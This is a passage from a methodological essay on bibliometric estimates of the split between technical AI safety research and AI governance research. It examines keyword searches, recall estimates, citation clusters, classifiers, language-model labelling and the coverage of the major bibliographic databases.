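Azmi and colleagues also mapped their keywords with VOSviewer, a program that links two keywords when they appear on the same record and groups those that often appear together. In their map, ethics is grouped with AI governance and responsible AI, adversarial attacks with robustness and cybersecurity, and existential risk with superintelligence and value alignment. Because these clusters are made up of keywords, their size does not directly measure the amount of research in each subfield.

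Azmi and colleagues' clusters are made of keywords, so a paper with the keywords "robustness" and "AI ethics" contributes to two of them. A subfield with ten standard technical terms will fill more of the map than a subfield with one, even if both have the same number of papers. The map includes only keywords that occurred at least five times, so a subfield whose researchers use many different terms for their work will be partly missing from it. Spelling also makes a difference. The list of frequent keywords has separate entries for "reinforcement learning" (66) and "reinforcement learnings" (38), despite an effort to standardise synonyms.

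Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) both mapped terms and sorted papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*, so the two methods can be compared directly. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for AI terms combined with `safe*`, `robust*` or `align*` (the asterisk stands for any ending), then narrowed the results with terms for stages of a system's life. This gave 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After screening and reading them, they kept 383.

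In their VOSviewer map of terms from titles and abstracts, the largest of four clusters concerned people and society, with themes such as trust and accountability. But when they sorted the papers by the type of risk addressed, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, which is a technical problem. Someone who relied only on the map could have concluded that most of the research was social.

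### Estimating recall from known papers

Anyone who has a list of relevant papers can use it to estimate how many a search misses. They look up each paper in the database by title, then check whether the query retrieves it. Medical researchers who test search methods call the result relative recall:

relative recall = known papers that the query retrieves / known papers in the database

Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, tested three searches for clinical trials on MEDLINE, a medical database. They checked the results against the 2,014 trials included in 105 published reviews, of which MEDLINE held 1,456. The broadest search retrieved 1,422 of those 1,456, or 98%, and the narrowest retrieved 1,322, or 91%. The researchers excluded the other 558 trials from these percentages because no query can find a paper that the database does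 not hold. Dividing 1,422 by all 2,014 trials gives 71%, which is the database's coverage multiplied by the search's recall.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher collects 100 AI governance papers from university reading lists and the references of policy reports. The database holds 60 of them, and the query retrieves 27 of those 60, so the estimated recall is 45%. The same query returns 500 records in total, of which an estimated 80%, or 400, are relevant, based on a sample. Dividing 400 by the recall of 0.45 gives an estimate of about 890 governance papers in the database.

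Suppose the researcher tests a technical search in the same way. It retrieves 72 of 90 known papers, for a recall of 80%, and returns 4,000 records with a precision of 90%. The estimated number of technical papers is therefore 4,000 × 0.9 / 0.8, or 4,500. The ratio was 8 to 1 in the raw counts but is about 5 to 1 after correction.

The corrected ratio is still uncertain, because 60 papers is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the governance search's recall is 33% to 58%, which implies between about 700 and 1,200 governance papers. The ratio could be anywhere from 3.7 to 6.5, even if all the other numbers are exact. Sampson and colleagues recommend a list of about 100 papers. The six policy works that Juric and colleagues cited would be far too few, because a query that retrieved three of them could plausibly have a recall anywhere from 19% to 81%.

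The source of the list of known papers matters even more than its length. If the researcher finds those papers by searching for "AI governance", a query containing that phrase will retrieve nearly all of them, even if it misses many other governance papers. Sampson and colleagues warn that relative recall can be high when actual recall is close to zero.

Papers used to develop a query also make a poor test of it. *The NICE search filters for treating and managing COVID-19* describes how a team at NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England, avoided this problem. The team had drafted its searches using records from its own guidelines, so it tested them on a new set from a separate register of COVID-19 studies.

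Méndez Isla and colleagues had no independent list of relevant papers, so they pooled the ones in the samples they had checked for all four search methods. They then calculated the share of this pool that each method had found, which they called pseudo-recall. It is useful for comparing the methods, but it doesn't account for papers that all four missed.

Even an independent list can favour one kind of paper. *A comparison of different methods of identifying publications* (2022), a study of searches for research on climate action, points out that measured recall depends heavily on the reference set. A query for "AI governance" might find most of the governance papers at computer science conferences but few of those in law reviews. Researchers can see this difference if they calculate recall separately for each type of venue instead of relying on a single average.

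## Sorting papers with citation clusters, classifiers and language models

A keyword search misses any governance paper that uses none of the chosen words. Citation clustering instead groups papers by their citations, since papers on the same subject tend to cite one another. A trained classifier learns from examples people have labelled, and a large language model can sort papers using only a written definition. Researchers have used all of these methods to estimate the size of AI safety research, but only one of the counts below has a separate figure for governance.

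### CSET's citation clusters

CSET's 2022 estimate came from its Map of Science, which divided research papers into clusters by citation. The basic idea is to treat each paper as a point and each citation as a link between two points, then look for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. Nobody has to choose search terms to form the clusters, but somebody then has to work out which ones are about AI safety. CSET did this in four steps:

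1. It compiled keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". It left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term in many areas of machine learning.
2. It listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. There were 42.
3. It read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. This left 13.
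4. It read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight.

The low threshold in the second step is the main advantage over a keyword search. If one paper in ten contains a keyword, the other nine can still count, even if their wording is quite different.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) |
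|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 |
| Total | 8 | 15,197 | 12,400 to 12,700 |

The last column multiplies the size of each cluster by CSET's estimate of how much of it was relevant. Reward learning has a range because CSET printed two different estimates for two of its clusters (for one, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix). The total leaves out relevant papers in other clusters. The five clusters that CSET dropped in the last step were all candidates for interpretability, and by its estimates they held about 530 relevant papers.

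The 15,197 papers were 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million in all clusters that were mostly AI research, and CSET concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. ETO later put the share at 2%, but it used a broader definition and counted papers one by one, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that the share more than doubled.

### Why governance papers may not form a cluster

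One of the clusters CSET left out held 1,268 papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that set out much of the technical agenda, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. CSET estimated that 41% of the cluster was relevant, just above the minimum. But fewer than half were AI papers, so the cluster failed the second step, and CSET described it only in an appendix.

A cluster of law and policy papers would probably fail for the same reason. The rule made sense for CSET, which was looking for technical research, but anyone who wants to count governance research this way needs a different one.

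Governance papers may also be too scattered to form their own cluster. Suppose 600 of them are spread evenly over 20 clusters of 1,000 papers each, on subjects such as medical ethics, data protection and self-driving cars. They make up 3% of each cluster, so a 5% threshold excludes all 20 and the count is zero. By contrast, one cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples and supplied 29% of CSET's total.

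Papers with few citation links are especially likely to scatter across clusters. ETO's *Research and Patent Clusters Dataset* describes the current method, which CSET and ETO last used to rebuild the clusters in December 2025. The software uses a paper to form clusters only if the paper is more than four years old and cites at least ten others, or is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one other and has been cited at least once. It dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 papers. It then assigns each paper from those clusters, and each paper that failed the age and citation test, to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to.

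A law article may cite mostly statutes, court rulings and government reports. Few of these are in the corpus, so the article can easily fail the test and end up in a cluster that other papers formed. Because of the 1,000-day rule, papers published after about March 2023 did not shape the current clusters, and these include nearly all governance research on ChatGPT and its successors.

The current method depends less on citations than the one CSET used in 2022, because it also links papers with similar titles and abstracts. This should help a thinly cited governance paper join the right cluster, if one exists. But a cluster is a group of connected papers and need not match any subject a funder has in mind. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warned in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, a CSET brief, that citation clusters do not correspond neatly to specific topics.

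### How ETO trained its classifier

A classifier judges each paper separately, so it can find relevant papers wherever they are. In 2023, CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared several ways of finding English-language AI papers, and a model trained on expert labels from arXiv did much better than the alternatives. That model had many examples to learn from because authors tag their papers by subject when they post them on arXiv. AI safety has no comparable collection of tagged papers, so ETO had to create one.

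According to ETO's *Merged Academic Corpus* documentation, the training material consisted of the 2,806 articles that staff had labelled by hand and another 15,000 unlabelled AI articles. ETO used weak supervision, in which people write rules that label articles roughly instead of labelling every article themselves. Each rule, or labelling function, can vote for a label or abstain.

ETO wrote 83 labelling functions. 69 of them matched particular words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and the other 14 used the group of similarly worded articles that the article belonged to. In the set ETO used to develop the functions, 99% of articles received at least one vote, and the average was about five. The votes conflicted on 10.5% of articles.

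ETO then used software to turn the votes into provisional labels, and trained a logistic regression model on them. Logistic regression gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. Most of the labelling functions look for particular words, so the classifier is still unlikely to label a governance paper as safety if the paper uses none of them.

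The precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8% given earlier come from a test on articles that ETO had set aside for validation. The harmonic mean of the two, known as F1, was 76.3%:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ETO also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the average of the model's F1 scores for identifying safety articles and for identifying all other articles.

The test was fairly small. ETO set aside 15% of its 2,806 labelled articles, or about 420, for validation. If about 130 of those were safety articles (an estimate derived in the next calculation), the 95% confidence intervals are 72% to 86% for recall and 65% to 80% for precision.

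### Why these error rates cannot hold for the whole corpus

ETO doesn't report the prevalence in its validation set, meaning the true fraction of articles that were about safety, but its four published figures are enough to calculate it. The calculation below is not ETO's, and it assumes that all four figures describe the same articles.

If the macro-averaged F1 is 82.5% and the F1 for safety articles is 76.3%, the F1 for other articles must be 2 × 82.5 − 76.3, or 88.7%. Call the prevalence p. The classifier finds 0.798p of the articles correctly and misses 0.202p. With a precision of 73.1%, it also wrongly flags 0.798p × 0.269 / 0.731, or 0.294p. The remaining 1 − 1.294p are articles on other subjects that it correctly rejects. The F1 for other articles is twice the correct rejections, divided by twice the correct rejections plus all the errors:

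(2 − 2.587p) / (2 − 2.092p) = 0.887

Solving this gives a prevalence of about 31%. For every 1,000 articles, the results would have looked like this:

| | Flagged as safety | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| Other articles | 91 | 600 | 691 |
| Total | 338 | 662 | 1,000 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 91 of the 691 articles on other subjects, a false-positive rate of about 13%. At that rate across all AI research, it would flag at least 13% of AI articles even if none were about safety. Yet ETO's published share is about 2%.

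The likely explanation is that the validation articles were unusually hard to classify. Because of how ETO chose its labelled articles, even those that weren't about safety tended to be close to the topic. An ordinary AI article on speech recognition or crop yields is much easier to reject, so the false-positive rate in the whole corpus must be about 2% at most.

The classifier makes fewer errors per article in the corpus, but its precision isn't necessarily higher there, because the corpus has far more irrelevant articles that it could wrongly flag. If the 45,000 flagged articles are 2% of the total, there are about 2.25 million AI articles. The table shows how the true number of safety articles depends on the false-positive rate, assuming recall is still 79.8%.

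| False-positive rate in the corpus | Precision | True number of safety articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 56,000 |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43,000 |
| 1% | 51% | 29,000 |
| 1.5% | 25% | 14,000 |

The published precision of 73.1% would be right if the false-positive rate in the corpus were about 0.55%, roughly one twenty-fourth of the rate in the validation set. The true rate may well be close to that, but the validation results don't show it. The earlier estimate of 41,000 real safety articles depended on this assumption.

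A classifier can be much less accurate on papers from a new source. In *AI on AI*, CSET researchers Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained a model to recognise AI research on arXiv. It was 96% accurate on arXiv papers but only 73% accurate on papers from thirteen leading conferences. ETO relies on a model of this type for its first step, deciding which articles are about AI.

Outsiders could check the precision of the safety classifier. CSET has released the classifier's predictions for English-language works in OpenAlex, one of the sources of ETO's corpus. Reading a random sample of 400 flagged articles would give the precision to within about five percentage points. Recall would take much more work to estimate. If 0.5% of the unflagged articles are about safety, a reader would have to go through 200 of them, on average, to find one that the classifier missed.

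### Correcting a count for known errors

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave a correction. For a classifier, the share of papers flagged has two parts, the relevant papers it finds and the irrelevant ones it flags by mistake:

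share flagged = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Rearranging gives the prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With ETO's figures, this is (0.02 − 0.131) / (0.798 − 0.131), or about −17%, which is impossible for a prevalence. According to a note in Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this correction, results below zero are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. So the formula can't correct ETO's 2% figure, but the negative result confirms that the error rates from the validation set don't apply to the corpus.

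The correction for classification errors works when the error rates were measured on papers like those being counted. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used it to account for false positives when estimating how many arXiv papers language models had written. It could also correct the estimated split between technical and governance research.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 papers are technical and 100 are about governance. A classifier labels 5% of the technical papers as governance and 20% of the governance papers as technical. It counts 80 + 45 = 125 governance papers and 875 technical ones, a ratio of 7 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The governance count is too high even though the classifier is four times as likely to mislabel a governance paper, because there are nine times as many technical papers. Applying the formula to the measured governance share of 12.5% gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05)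 = 10%, the true share.

In practice, the researcher would have to estimate the 5% from a sample. If 10 of 200 technical papers were mislabelled, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 3% to 9%. The corrected governance share could then be between 5% and 13%, and the ratio of technical to governance papers between about 7 to 1 and 19 to 1. Small errors in the false-positive rate affect the correction more when a subfield is rarer, so governance research needs a larger sample than technical research does.

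### A language model's count of conference papers

A large language model can classify papers without any labelled examples, so counting them takes much less work. The 2026 study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the title and abstract of each of 55,794 accepted papers and written definitions of its four classes. The study then divided the papers classed as safety into subdomains and scored them on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to each.

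| Conference year | Share classed as safety | Number classed as safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability, 457 on training models to be aligned, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Only 26, about one in 90, were on policy and governance, and another eight were on strategy and forecasting. However, policy researchers seldom publish at these conferences.

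The study's team published the classification rubric, the data and the model's stated reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check individual decisions. The team adjusted the prompt until the classification seemed fair by its own criteria, but reported no precision or recall from a hand-labelled sample. It estimated an error rate only for identifying the organisations behind the papers, where it thought it had missed about 10% of affiliations. It also considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but dropped the idea because it found that language models judged this poorly.

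The growth looks real even without error rates. In 2019 the model labelled only nine of 2,701 papers as safety, so its false-positive rate that year was at most about 0.3%. At that rate, it would have wrongly labelled no more than about 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026, though the rate may have risen because more abstracts now mention alignment or safety in passing. The governance figure is much less reliable. If the model mistakenly put just 1% of the other safety papers under policy and governance, they would account for 23 of the 26.

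In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. They classed 2,182 papers, or 3.1%, as safety, close to the conference study's 3.2% for the same years. The ten conferences include the three in the conference study, along with others on AI, language processing and ethics. Both studies also define safety in similar ways, with an emphasis on highly capable systems and misalignment. The match suggests that such counts are repeatable, but two models could still make the same mistakes.

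Silva and Oduro found that safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Their scheme assigns each paper to only one class and has no class for governance. It places research on unaccountable decisions under ethics. A paper on auditing hiring software for discrimination would probably count as ethics too, whether it proposed a statistical test or a new law.

### Which papers reach the model

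A language model can only find relevant papers among those it receives. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 conference papers but gave their language model only those that matched at least one of their keywords. The model could improve precision by removing irrelevant papers from this set, but it could not recover papers that the keywords had missed. Their keyword lists caught 80% of known ethics papers, so the recall of the whole process for such papers was at most 80%.

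*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database that used citations for this first step. The author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find AI safety papers and added papers from existing lists, for a total of about 350. The author then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all. Claude confidently classified roughly 3,000 of them as AI safety, then read and summarised those.

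The author acknowledges that the result is biased towards the original 350 papers and under-represents work that is not on arXiv. Claude would never be given a governance paper that cites two of the original papers and thirty government documents. If few of the original papers were about governance, many governance papers would be missed in this way, and improving the model would not help.

### How well language models agree with people

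Most tests of language models as annotators concern subjects other than AI safety, but they give some idea of how accurate the models might be. In an early test, Toney-Wails and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled arXiv papers as AI or not with 94% accuracy, against 96% for their trained classifier. Aiken and colleagues later used a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find papers on two narrower subjects. For the development of large language models, precision was 88% and recall was 100%. For chip design and fabrication, precision was similar at 86%, but recall was 73%. If recall differed as much between technical and governance research, the ratio of the two counts would be off by more than a third.

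Two models can also give different totals for the same papers. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini to pick out research on African language processing from 36,494 papers. GPT-4.1 selected 1,630 and Gemini 2,281, with 1,569 in common. The research team read all 2,281 and confirmed 1,902, so Gemini's precision was 83%. GPT-4.1 missed at least 333 of the confirmed papers, or 17%. Nobody checked the papers that both models had rejected, so the recall of each is unknown. Most of the disagreements were over Arabic papers on tasks such as sign language and reading text from images, where the boundary of the subject is less clear.

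*What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, a 2026 study of research on text generation, has a similar limitation. It checked its labels against 110 papers that people had annotated, all of which a majority of the models had already identified as text-generation research. The check could therefore reveal false positives but not missed papers. It found some false positives, and most of the models' errors on two later questions occurred on those papers.

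On some tasks, models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) had people and models record how language-processing papers reported their use of human annotators. Two people agreed 79.2% of the time, and the best model agreed with people 79.9% of the time. But agreement was unstable for rare categories, and governance is a rare category in most collections of AI papers.

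Agreement between models is weaker evidence. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labeled research questions in astronomy. The kappa between the two human readers was only 0.17, and the models' kappas with the professional reader were little better, at 0.17 to 0.26. Yet two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other. The task was much vaguer than deciding whether a paper is about AI governance, so the gap may be smaller there. But the result shows that two models can share an interpretation that people don't, so the close match between the two conference counts doesn't prove that either is accurate.

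*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how often labels from language models lead researchers to a wrong statistical conclusion. Even with the best models, this happened about a third of the time, more often because researchers missed a real difference than because they found a false one. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk, so rewriting the prompt is unlikely to solve the problem. With 1,000 labels from people and none from a model, the risk was still about 20%, so a few hundred hand-labelled papers may not be enough to settle a close comparison between two subfields.

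## Which fields and venues the databases cover

A classifier can only count papers in the database. If a database holds most machine learning papers but few law articles, governance research will look smaller than it is, even if the classifier is accurate. Whether this happens depends on how works get into each database.

### How works get in

Web of Science and Scopus select which journals and conference series to cover, so they leave out good articles in journals that neither has accepted. They can also miss articles published before a journal was accepted. Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar (2018), in *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, looked up 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006 and found that Web of Science lacked 208. Of those, 56% had appeared in a journal or conference that Web of Science began to cover only later,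 and it rarely adds older volumes. Another 24% came from volumes or issues missing from journals and conferences it already covered.

A database can show a false trend when it starts covering a journal late. If it adds a governance journal in 2022, its count of governance papers jumps that year, even if the journal had been publishing at the same rate for a decade.

Google Scholar finds articles with a crawler rather than from a list of accepted journals, and agreements with publishers let the crawler reach articles behind paywalls. Microsoft Academic, the retired service whose data OpenAlex started from, similarly used the Bing search engine's crawler. OpenAlex also gathers its records automatically. A law review doesn't need an editor's approval to get into these databases, but software has to be able to find its articles and recognise them as academic.

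Other databases depend on what publishers send. Crossref registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers that most journal articles now carry, and publishers describe each work they register. Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020), in *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, note that Dimensions, a commercial database, relies heavily on Crossref, so a journal that doesn't register its articles can easily be missing from both. Registered items also aren't always research. Visser and colleagues found lists of editorial board members among Crossref's records, and both databases label anything that appears in a journal as an article.

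These rules produce databases of very different sizes. For works from 2008 to 2017, Visser and colleagues counted 27 million documents in Scopus, 36 million in Dimensions and 73 million in Microsoft Academic. Most of Microsoft Academic's extra content seems to be real research, since 26 of the 30 random documents they checked that had no match in Scopus were scientific. However, each Scopus document could match only one record, so the preprint of an article already in Scopus counted as extra content.

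### Coverage of technical and social fields

*The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (Mongeon and Paul-Hus, 2015) compares the two databases' 2014 journal lists with Ulrich's, a directory of about 63,000 active academic journals. The percentages here come from its journal counts.

| Field | Journals in Ulrich's | In Web of Science | In Scopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences and engineering | 17,213 | 34% | 39% |
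| Biomedical research | 13,232 | 28% | 47% |
| Social sciences | 22,519 | 13% | 25% |
| Arts and humanities | 9,559 | 12% | 19% |

A journal in the natural sciences or engineering was about 1.6 times as likely as a social science journal to be in Scopus, and 2.6 times as likely to be in Web of Science. A count of papers may be wrong by different factors, because this comparison gives a journal that publishes ten articles a year the same weight as one that publishes a thousand, and it leaves out conferences, where much AI research appears. The Web of Science list also lacked the Emerging Sources Citation Index, a large set of journals that Web of Science has since added.

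In *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020), Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues came closer to measuring coverage of individual papers. They compared citations because nobody outside Google can download Google Scholar's full list of documents. For 2,515 highly cited documents, they collected every citing work listed in each database, about 3.07 million citations in all. If Google Scholar lists a citing paper and Scopus doesn't, Scopus probably lacks that paper.

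The table shows the percentage of all known citations that each database found in two broad fields. The last column divides the first percentage by the second.

| Database | Engineering and computer science | Social sciences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 88% | 88% | 1.0 |
| Microsoft Academic | 63% | 47% | 1.3 |
| Scopus | 61% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Dimensions | 54% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Web of Science | 48% | 33% | 1.5 |

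The last column estimates the coverage term in the formula for comparing two subfields. If Scopus covered technical safety papers at the rate it covers computer science, and governance papers at the rate it covers social science, a Scopus count of 9 technical papers for each governance paper would mean a true ratio of about 6 to 1. Scopus would miss a larger share of ethics papers in philosophy journals, since it found only 31% of the citations in the humanities, about half its share in computer science.

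The total behind these percentages leaves out any paper that none of the databases found, so they are not true coverage rates. Each citation is counted under the field of the cited document, so a law article that cites a computer science paper counts under computer science. Google Scholar's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers did not remove duplicates within each database, and a second copy of a paper looked like one that the others had missed. Much of the rest of the lead comes from works that selective databases were never meant to hold. *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, the group's earlier version of the study, found that 48% to 65% of the citations unique to Google Scholar, depending on the field, came from non-journal sources such as theses, books and conference papers.

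The gap in coverage between fields is much smaller for highly cited papers. Martín-Martín and colleagues found that Scopus covered 97.5% of the highly cited documents in engineering and computer science and 91.4% of those in the social sciences. That is a ratio of 1.07, compared with 1.5 for the works that cite them. Web of Science covered 88.4% and 82.5%, which is also a ratio of 1.07. So most of the distortion comes from papers that few people cite. Counting only highly cited papers would largely avoid it, but would measure the division of influential work, which may differ from the division of all work.

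### Law

Microsoft Academic had more social science citations overall than Scopus or Web of Science, but it had a gap in law. Martín-Martín and colleagues compared it with Web of Science alone and found that 46% of the citations to law papers were only in Web of Science. In the computing systems category, 73% of citations were only in Microsoft Academic.

These two percentages are enough to work out how much the choice of database could change the ratio of computing to law citations. Web of Science had 27% of the computing citations and at least 46% of the law citations, while Microsoft Academic had at least 73% and 54%, respectively. The ratio in Web of Science was therefore at most 0.59 times (0.27 / 0.46) the ratio in the two databases combined, and the ratio in Microsoft Academic was at least 1.35 times (0.73 / 0.54) the combined ratio. Switching from Web of Science to Microsoft Academic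 would raise the ratio by a factor of at least 2.3.

Computing systems and law are among the most extreme of the 252 categories in the study, and the gap for AI research is probably smaller. The data are also from 2019, before OpenAlex existed, but OpenAlex started with Microsoft Academic's records and may have inherited some of the gap. Moving a count of governance research from Scopus to OpenAlex could add papers from political science and lose some from law reviews.

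### Conference papers, preprints and books

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so a selective journal index has gaps in technical work too. In engineering and computer science, Web of Science lacked 66 of the 570 highly cited documents that Martín-Martín and colleagues looked up, and 40 of the 66 were conference papers. Scopus lacked 14, including four conference papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes a similar result for research on human-computer interaction, where Scopus covered conference proceedings more broadly than Web of Science.

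Preprints are a bigger problem for Scopus and Web of Science. Microsoft Academic and Dimensions covered them in 2019, but Scopus did not. This mattered little for highly cited documents from 2006, since only three of the 219 missing from Scopus or Web of Science were preprints, all in mathematics. Preprint coverage probably matters much more for AI safety, where many researchers post their work on arXiv first and some never publish it anywhere else.

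Books and book chapters are more common in law, philosophy and the social sciences. Scopus covers some of them, but Visser and colleagues found many more chapters in Crossref and Dimensions, only a small share of which were also in Scopus.

"Web of Science" can refer to different collections, because institutions subscribe to its indexes separately. Visser and colleagues had the conference index but not the Book Citation Index or the Emerging Sources Citation Index, and their version contained about two-thirds of Scopus's documents. Martín-Martín and colleagues searched all the indexes in the main collection and found 83% of the citations that Scopus had found. They suggest that the extra indexes explain part of the difference. A Web of Science count is hard to interpret unless readers know which indexes it covers.

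The net effect can be to overstate the share of either technical or governance work, as an invented example shows. A field has 1,000 technical papers: 200 in journals, 500 at conferences and 300 available only as preprints. It also has 200 governance papers: 120 in journals and law reviews, 20 at conferences, 30 in books and 30 available only as preprints. The database covers every technical journal but only half of the governance articles in journals and law reviews, and no books.

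| What the database includes | Technical papers | Governance papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 200 | 60 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Journals and conferences | 700 | 80 | 8.8 to 1 |
| Journals, conferences and preprints | 1,000 | 110 | 9.1 to 1 |
| All papers that exist | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |

The journal-only database overstates the ratio of governance to technical work because it lacks half of the journal articles on governance but an even larger share of the technical work. Adding conferences increases the number of papers, but the ratio is then too low, and by a larger factor.

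Scopus probably gives too high a ratio of technical to governance papers, because it covers most major conferences but is weak in the social sciences. Its lack of preprints lowers the ratio and could cancel this bias if enough technical safety work appears only on arXiv. Web of Science is harder to predict because it misses more conference papers, and a version without the conference index could easily understate technical research. OpenAlex covers preprints well, so it probably overstates technical research relative to law and, to a lesser extent, social science. Google Scholar appears to have the most even coverage of the four, but its search tools make it the hardest to count with.

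None of these comparisons treated AI safety separately, so the size of the error is unknown. Researchers could measure it by looking up the list of known papers, described earlier for testing recall, in each database and calculating coverage separately for journals, conferences, law reviews, books and preprints.

### Choosing the venues in advance

Some researchers avoid databases and collect every paper from a fixed list of conferences. This covers those conferences almost completely, but the choice of conferences can determine how the field appears to divide.

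Of the 69,290 papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, 76.5% came from four machine learning conferences and 21.1% from three language-processing conferences. Only 2.5% came from the three conferences on ethics and society: FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which is about using algorithms and economic mechanisms to improve equity and access to opportunity. The machine learning and language-processing conferences accounted for 97.1% of the safety papers but 65.8% of the ethics papers.

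The table shows how the same data would look with a shorter list of conferences. Some of the ethics counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Years | Conferences counted | Safety papers | Ethics papers | Ethics papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | All ten | 2,182 | 4,226 | 1.9 |
| 2020–2025 | Machine learning and language only | 2,119 | 2,780 | 1.3 |
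| 2020–2025 | Ethics and society only | 63 | 1,445 | 23 |
| 2025 | All ten | 1,282 | 1,213 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | Machine learning and language only | 1,255 | 836 | 0.7 |
| 2025 | Ethics and society only | 27 | 377 | 14 |

Safety papers made up 3.1% of the total at the seven machine learning and language conferences and 3.7% at the three ethics conferences, so the choice of venues hardly affects the safety share. Ethics papers made up 4.1% at the machine learning and language conferences and about 85% at the ethics conferences, so the measured size of ethics research depends heavily on how many of these specialist conferences are included.

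Silva and Oduro's finding that safety overtook ethics in 2025 depends on which conferences are counted. Safety led by only 69 papers. AIES published 238 papers that year, and one more conference of that size, with the same mix as the existing three, would have kept ethics ahead by adding about 195 ethics papers and 14 safety papers. The trend towards safety is more robust, because safety also grew much faster than ethics at the seven machine learning and language conferences.

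The choice of venues also affects which kinds of ethics research are counted. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy. At FAccT and AIES, they were spread over governance, participation and accountability, topics that rarely appear at machine learning conferences. Research on race was even more concentrated, with the three ethics conferences publishing 55% of the 254 papers that focused on it.

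Governance isn't one of Silva and Oduro's four main classes, but they also sorted safety and ethics papers by topic. They found 183 ethics papers on governance and law, 140 of them on regulation and standards, and 21 safety papers on policy and governance. These 204 papers make up about 0.3% of the collection, roughly six times the share in the 2026 study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

If all the safety papers outside Silva and Oduro's policy group count as technical, there are about 11 technical papers for each governance paper, compared with nearly 90 in the three-conference study. Most of this difference comes from including governance papers classed under ethics, since the safety class alone would give a ratio of about 100 to 1. But a list without FAccT and AIES would contain fewer of those papers. Neither study covers law reviews or journals of political science and public policy, so neither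 ratio describes governance research as a whole.

The effect of a definition also depends on the venue. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers in both collections. The labels agreed for 96.6% of papers from FAccT but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. Nearly any reasonable definition gives the same count at a conference devoted to ethics, but at a general machine learning conference the definition can affect the count as much as the papers do.

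### Missing abstracts

A search can miss a relevant paper even when the database includes it. ETO reports that 51% of the articles in its corpus have no abstract in any language. An article called "Who Pays When the Machine Is Wrong?" might be entirely about liability for AI, but a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it without the abstract.

The 51% covers all disciplines, so the figure for AI research may be lower. Abstracts are available for conference papers. When Silva and Oduro collected papers mainly from the conferences' own proceedings, only 54 of 69,344 lacked a usable abstract. Even in this unusually complete collection, the gap fell mostly outside machine learning. The four machine learning conferences lost no papers for lack of an abstract, while EAAMO lost 15, about 12% of its total.

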